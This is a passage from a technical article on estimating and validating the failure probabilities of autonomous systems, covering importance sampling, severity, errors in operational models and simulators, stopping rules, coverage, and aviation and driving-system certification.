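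Importance sampling does not remove these errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's replies. But it can make a single error easier to notice. Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵ and half of 1,000 replies from an altered model are real failures, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. An ordinary safe reply has a weight of about 2, so wrongly flagging one raises the estimate from 0.00001 to 0.002. A person who reads the flagged replies from the highest weight down would find this mistake immediately. With plain sampling, every flagged reply counts equally, so people would have to read all of them to remove the false alarms.

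The definition of failure also affects the judge's mistakes and the result. Broadwater counts harmful replies, gibberish and replies the judge could not classify as failures. The keyword test used by Jones and colleagues would count a refusal that mentioned the keyword. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, lowering the toxicity threshold for failure from 5 to 3 raised the failure probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. They could calculate the new value from the replies they already had. The methods based on altered or guided sampling had concentrated on replies scoring above 5, and reusing their replies in the same way gave less than half the new value.

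## What the results can support in a judgement of risk

The maker of the braking car has to decide what to repair first, where customers may use the car and whether to sell it. Each decision depends on a different result.

Engineers start repairs with the likely failures, which Moss and colleagues consider the most useful to fix before a system goes into service. But the single most likely failure isn't always the best one to fix first. At the crossing with 32 failing conditions, the parked van causes four of the 34.1 collisions per million approaches, so repairing that fault removes 12 per cent of them. Each of the thirty dusk conditions is rarer, but if they share a cause, such as a camera that needs more light, one repair removes 88 per cent. Engineers should therefore group failures by cause and compare how much each repair would reduce the probability of failure. They also have to test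 again after a repair, because it can introduce new failures.

With a map of the failure region, the maker can also keep the system out of the conditions where it fails. For example, restricting the car to daylight removes the dusk conditions. If a tenth of all approaches happen outside daylight, 4.1 collisions remain per 900,000 approaches, or 4.6 per million. Such a restriction works only if the car can recognise the forbidden conditions in time. A light sensor can detect dusk, but no sensor on the car can detect a pedestrian who is still behind a van.

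The failure probability is the result to compare with a risk limit, and its upper confidence bound should be below that limit. In the example where the car fails when u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 7, importance sampling gave 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 6 per cent after 1,000 runs. The upper 95 per cent confidence bound is 9.6 × 10⁻⁴, so the car just meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 approaches, provided that the operational model and the simulator are right.

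### Adding severity

In a failure probability, a collision that bruises a pedestrian counts the same as one that kills. The most likely failure can be even more misleading about severity, because with continuous inputs it usually lies on the edge of the failure region, where the car barely touches the pedestrian.

One way to add severity is to give each failure a cost h(x) and compute the expected harm:

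Σ p(x) h(x), summed over all failing x.

Suppose, using invented values, that a collision at the parked van happens at walking pace and does 1 unit of harm, a collision at dusk does 5, and hitting the sprinter at full speed does 100. Per million approaches, collisions at the van then cause 4 units of harm, collisions at dusk 150 and collisions with the sprinter 10. Collisions with the sprinter are forty times rarer than those at the van but cause more than twice as much harm in total.

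Engineers who don't want to put a price on injuries can repeat the analysis for severe failures only. If a collision counts as severe when u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 9, the distance β rises from 3.13 to 4.02 and the probability falls to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 30 times lower than for all collisions. If the car also has the fault that makes it ignore very slow pedestrians (u₁ ≤ −3.2), it hits them without braking, so all of these collisions are severe, with a probability of 6.9 × 10⁻⁴. The most likely failure is still the mild one at (1.4, 2.8), but slow pedestrians now account for 96 per cent of severe collisions.

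Xue, Wang and Wang (2026), in *JTA*, account for severity when planning tests. They weight each scenario by its criticality and calculate the weighted share that a team can test adequately, meaning that it can create the scenario, observe the result and trace a failure to its cause. If three scenarios have weights of 5, 1 and 1 and the team can test only the last two, the score is 29 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without weighting. Xue and colleagues applied the framework to ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, and found that its tests for a lost radio link were fairly mature, but that errors in the aircraft's estimate of its own state were harder to validate. The score measures how well a team can test for a failure, so it complements the failure probability but can't replace it.

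### When the operational model is slightly wrong

The braking car met its limit of one in 1,000 under the assumed distributions of walking speed and sensor delay. The table shows what happens if these distributions are slightly wrong.

| Error in the operational model | β | Failure probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ | – |
| Standard deviation of walking speed 10% larger | 3.07 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 times |
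| Standard deviation of sensor delay 10% larger | 2.90 | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 times |
| Both standard deviations 10% larger | 2.85 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 times |
| Average delay 0.31 s instead of 0.30 s | 2.95 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 times |

Each of these errors puts the car over the limit, and each is easy to make. An engineer who estimates a standard deviation from 50 measurements of a normally distributed quantity is typically off by about ten per cent, and reducing this to one per cent takes about 5,000 measurements. The table also shows that extra data on sensor delay would help more than extra data on walking speed.

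Probability estimates for rarer failures are more sensitive to errors in the assumed input distribution. If both standard deviations are ten per cent larger than assumed, an estimate of one in a million is nearly eight times too low, and an estimate of one in a billion is about 25 times too low. The shape of the distribution matters even more. The logistic distribution looks much like the normal distribution near its centre but produces extreme values more often. If a system fails when its single input exceeds 3.13 standard deviations, switching from normal to logistic raises the failure probability about fourfold. If the threshold is six standard deviations, the same switch raises the probability about 19,000-fold. Few engineers have enough records of such extreme conditions to know which shape is right.

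Errors in the operational model often change the most likely failure much less than they change the failure probability. If the standard deviations of walking speed and delay are both ten per cent larger, the most likely failure still has a walking speed of 1.68 metres a second and a delay of 0.44 seconds. An operational model can therefore be accurate enough for choosing a repair but too inaccurate for comparing the failure probability with a limit. The most likely failure can change, however, when two failures are almost equally likely. In the version of the car that ignores slow pedestrians, the two nearest failures are at distances of 3.13 and 3.2. If walking speed varies ten per cent more than assumed, these distances become 3.07 and 2.91, and the second failure, which involves a slow pedestrian, becomes the most likely.

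An input that the tester leaves out can't affect the result. The search on the runway detector varied only the glide slope and the distance to the runway. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and other airports. Until then, the estimated failure probability applies only to the simulator's settings for those inputs. Since nobody knows the true operational model, a tester can repeat the calculation with several plausible models and report the range of estimates.

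### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can be wrong even when every input has the right distribution. Suppose the braking car's real sensor always takes 0.02 seconds longer than the simulated one. The real failure probability is then 2.8 × 10⁻³, about three times the estimate. In ordinary driving, the simulator would predict the wrong outcome only about once in 500 approaches, so a few hundred road tests could easily miss the error.

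Tests chosen from the results can find an error in the simulator much faster. For example, on a closed track, a tester moves a foam dummy at 1.66 metres a second and adds 0.13 seconds to the average sensor delay. The simulator predicts that the car will just stop in time, but the real car hits the dummy. This single test near the predicted boundary between stopping and collision exposes an error that hardly shows under average conditions. The tester should also compare measured quantities such as stopping distance, because near the boundary even a harmless error can turn a pass into a failure.

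Moss and colleagues propose flying a representative set of test points that are safe to fly and comparing the runway detector's outputs with those in simulation. These can include points where the detector failed, since a missed runway does no harm while a pilot is landing the aircraft. If flight and simulation agree at all 30 of 30 randomly chosen points, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that they disagree in less than about ten per cent of such conditions. The estimated failure probability was 0.6 per cent, so 30 flights could reveal a gross error in the simulator but could not confirm the estimate. The flights would also leave the dangerous approaches unchecked.

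Practitioners surveyed by Song and colleagues rated the credibility of simulators and their gap to reality 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency, behind only two questions about end-to-end driving systems, which scored 4.4. They doubted that altering individual pixels in a camera image represents anything a real camera would record. They took simulated tests of pedestrians' clothing more seriously, because they had seen real systems miss people whose clothes blended into the background.

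### When testing may stop

Suppose a tester wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. If it were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of N passes in a row would be 0.999^N. This falls below 5 per cent at N = 2,995, so about 3,000 random runs without a failure are enough.

Corso and colleagues quote a different bound for the same situation, Hoeffding's inequality:

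Pr[P(fail) ≥ p₀] ≤ 2 exp(−2Np₀²).

With p₀ = 0.001, the right-hand side falls to 5 per cent only after about 1.8 million runs. Hoeffding's inequality is weaker because it holds for any results between 0 and 1 and does not account for how little pass/fail results vary when failures are rare. The number of runs it requires grows with 1/p₀², while the number required by the exact calculation grows with 1/p₀. For a limit of one in a million, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.8 trillion runs and the exact calculation three million. The exact calculation is valid for independent pass/fail runs, so testers have no reason to use the larger number.

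A rule that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs fails a tenth as often as the requirement allows, but it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. A tester can allow for one failure by planning about 4,740 runs. The tester has to fix the plan in advance, because restarting the count after every failure will eventually produce 2,995 passes in a row from almost any system.

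Restarting after a repair is more reasonable, because the software has changed, but it still gives the developer many attempts to pass by luck. If 14 successive versions each fail on average once in 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one passes the test is 51 per cent.

Corso and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version, which starts from a *prior*, a distribution that represents the tester's beliefs about the failure probability before testing. If the tester considers all values equally likely, the tester needs 2,994 runs, almost the same as before. A prior equivalent to 1,000 earlier passes reduces the number to 1,994. This reduction is justified only if the earlier passes are good evidence about the current software.

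These counts, like the 3/N limit, hold only for independent draws from p(x), so they don't apply to tests chosen by a search. For example, a search may use 2,900 of its 3,000 runs on tiny variations of one near miss, which together provide little more information than a single run. Testers can use both methods by searching first, repairing the failures they find, and then freezing the software and running a fresh random sample from p(x). If they repair a failure from that sample, they need a new sample for the repaired version.

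Importance sampling is an exception, because the tester knows the proposal q(x) and can correct for it with the weights w. Even so, the number of runs can overstate the evidence. A common measure is the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw².

If 999 runs have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about four. Corso and colleagues treat a low effective sample size as a sign of a poor proposal, but a high one is less informative because the proposal may have missed a whole failure region.

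### How well the tests cover the design space

When nobody has a credible p(x), or failures are too rare to count, testers can instead measure how thoroughly they have explored the design space. One such measure is *dispersion*, the radius of the largest ball in the design space that contains no test point. For one input between 0 and 10, with tests at 1, 2, 3 and 9, the largest gap runs from 3 to 9, so the dispersion is 3.

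Dispersion depends only on the worst gap and is hard to compute with many inputs. A common substitute lays a grid of n points with spacing δ over the space and averages the gaps:

C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(d_j, δ)/δ,

where d_j is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. Coverage C is 1 when there is a test at every grid point. For the four tests above, it is 0.36 with a spacing of 1 and 0.50 with a spacing of 2, so a coverage figure means little without the grid.

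*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference between the share of tests inside a box and the share of the design space that the box occupies, taken over all boxes that start at one fixed corner of the space. In the example, the box from 0 to 3 contains three quarters of the tests but 30 per cent of the space, which gives a discrepancy of 0.45 and a coverage of 0.55. Corso and colleagues define it over all possible subregions, which can't be meant literally. The discrepancy would then always be 1, because a subregion made up of tiny areas around each test point would contain every test and almost none of the space.

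High coverage doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. On the Representative test problem, a regular grid had higher coverage than Bayesian safety validation, 0.77 against 0.64, but its estimate of the failure probability was far less accurate. Coverage gives very unlikely parts of the design space as much weight as likely ones. A small failure region can also fit between the tests. A grid with 11 values per input leaves gaps of a tenth of each input's range, and with ten inputs it requires 26 billion tests.

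For long sequences of disturbances, testers can instead measure coverage over the states the system reaches. Many states may be unreachable, so coverage may never approach 1. Testers can therefore stop when more tests hardly increase it. But coverage also stops growing when a search is stuck, so they should try a different search method before concluding that nothing is left to explore.

### Aircraft certification

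Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method was supplementing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft, alongside the traditional procedures of the aircraft software standard DO-178C. The runway detector was a prototype part for this project. In April of that year, Xwing (2023) announced that it had submitted a certification plan for its autonomous flight system to the FAA, which started the approval process. The company aimed to meet the safety requirements for traditional passenger aircraft, and described its project as the first for an uncrewed aircraft system to include AI.

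Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, bought Xwing's autonomy division in June 2024 (Joby Aviation, *Joby Acquires Xwing Autonomy Division, Looks Ahead to Autonomous Flight*, 2024). In September 2026, a converted Cessna Caravan using the division's technology crossed the United States. In *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, Ryan (2026) reports that it covered 3,199 miles and taxied, took off and landed autonomously while a safety pilot on board made no control inputs. Ryan mentions no FAA certification, and the flight is not evidence that the FAA has accepted the estimated failure probability.

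Joby reports more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours for the system. Even if none of 400 flights had a serious failure, and all were representative of future flights with the same software, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of such failures would be about one in 134 flights. This many flights can be used to check a simulator, but they are too few to demonstrate the low failure rates that aviation requires.

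For ACAS X, the search contributed examples of failures to the certification case, while the probabilities came from random simulation.

European rules for AI in aviation are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering both AI that assists people and AI that works with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its AI component. Defining the conditions in which the component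 must work remains a key difficulty, which a tester also faces before choosing a design space or an operational model.

### Driving systems in industry and regulation

The 21 practitioners in the review by Song and colleagues all work for one carmaker, so their answers may not represent the industry. They already test driving systems with techniques similar to subset simulation and related sampling methods. They named the number of inputs as the main obstacle, since even simple traffic scenes need many parameters. They also questioned how published methods handle so many parameters and which ones they include.

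Many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives that engineers can't freely modify, so they can't use a search that changes the scene and runs it again. Methods that chain several neural networks together are also hard to fit into existing tools. The practitioners particularly valued CCTest, a method that uses the physics of braking and acceleration to construct the hardest situations a car can still handle. Such tests leave out unavoidable collisions, and differences between systems are clearest near this limit.

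The practitioners had not settled when testing is complete. Song and colleagues list four open questions: what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it, and what it implies about safety.

New international rules leave much of this to the manufacturer. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first such rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. They require a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for the road. The proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) calls for tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and for monitoring once the vehicles are in service. According to UN News (2026), virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, so a manufacturer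 that relies on simulated failures must also show that its simulator is accurate enough.

The rules set no single performance figure that every system must reach, according to Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer can include an estimated failure probability in its safety case, but it has to justify the limit it chose, the operational model and the simulator as well as the estimate itself. Monitoring in service can test these assumptions. If pedestrians step out from behind vans more often than the operational model assumed, the manufacturer has to recalculate the risk.
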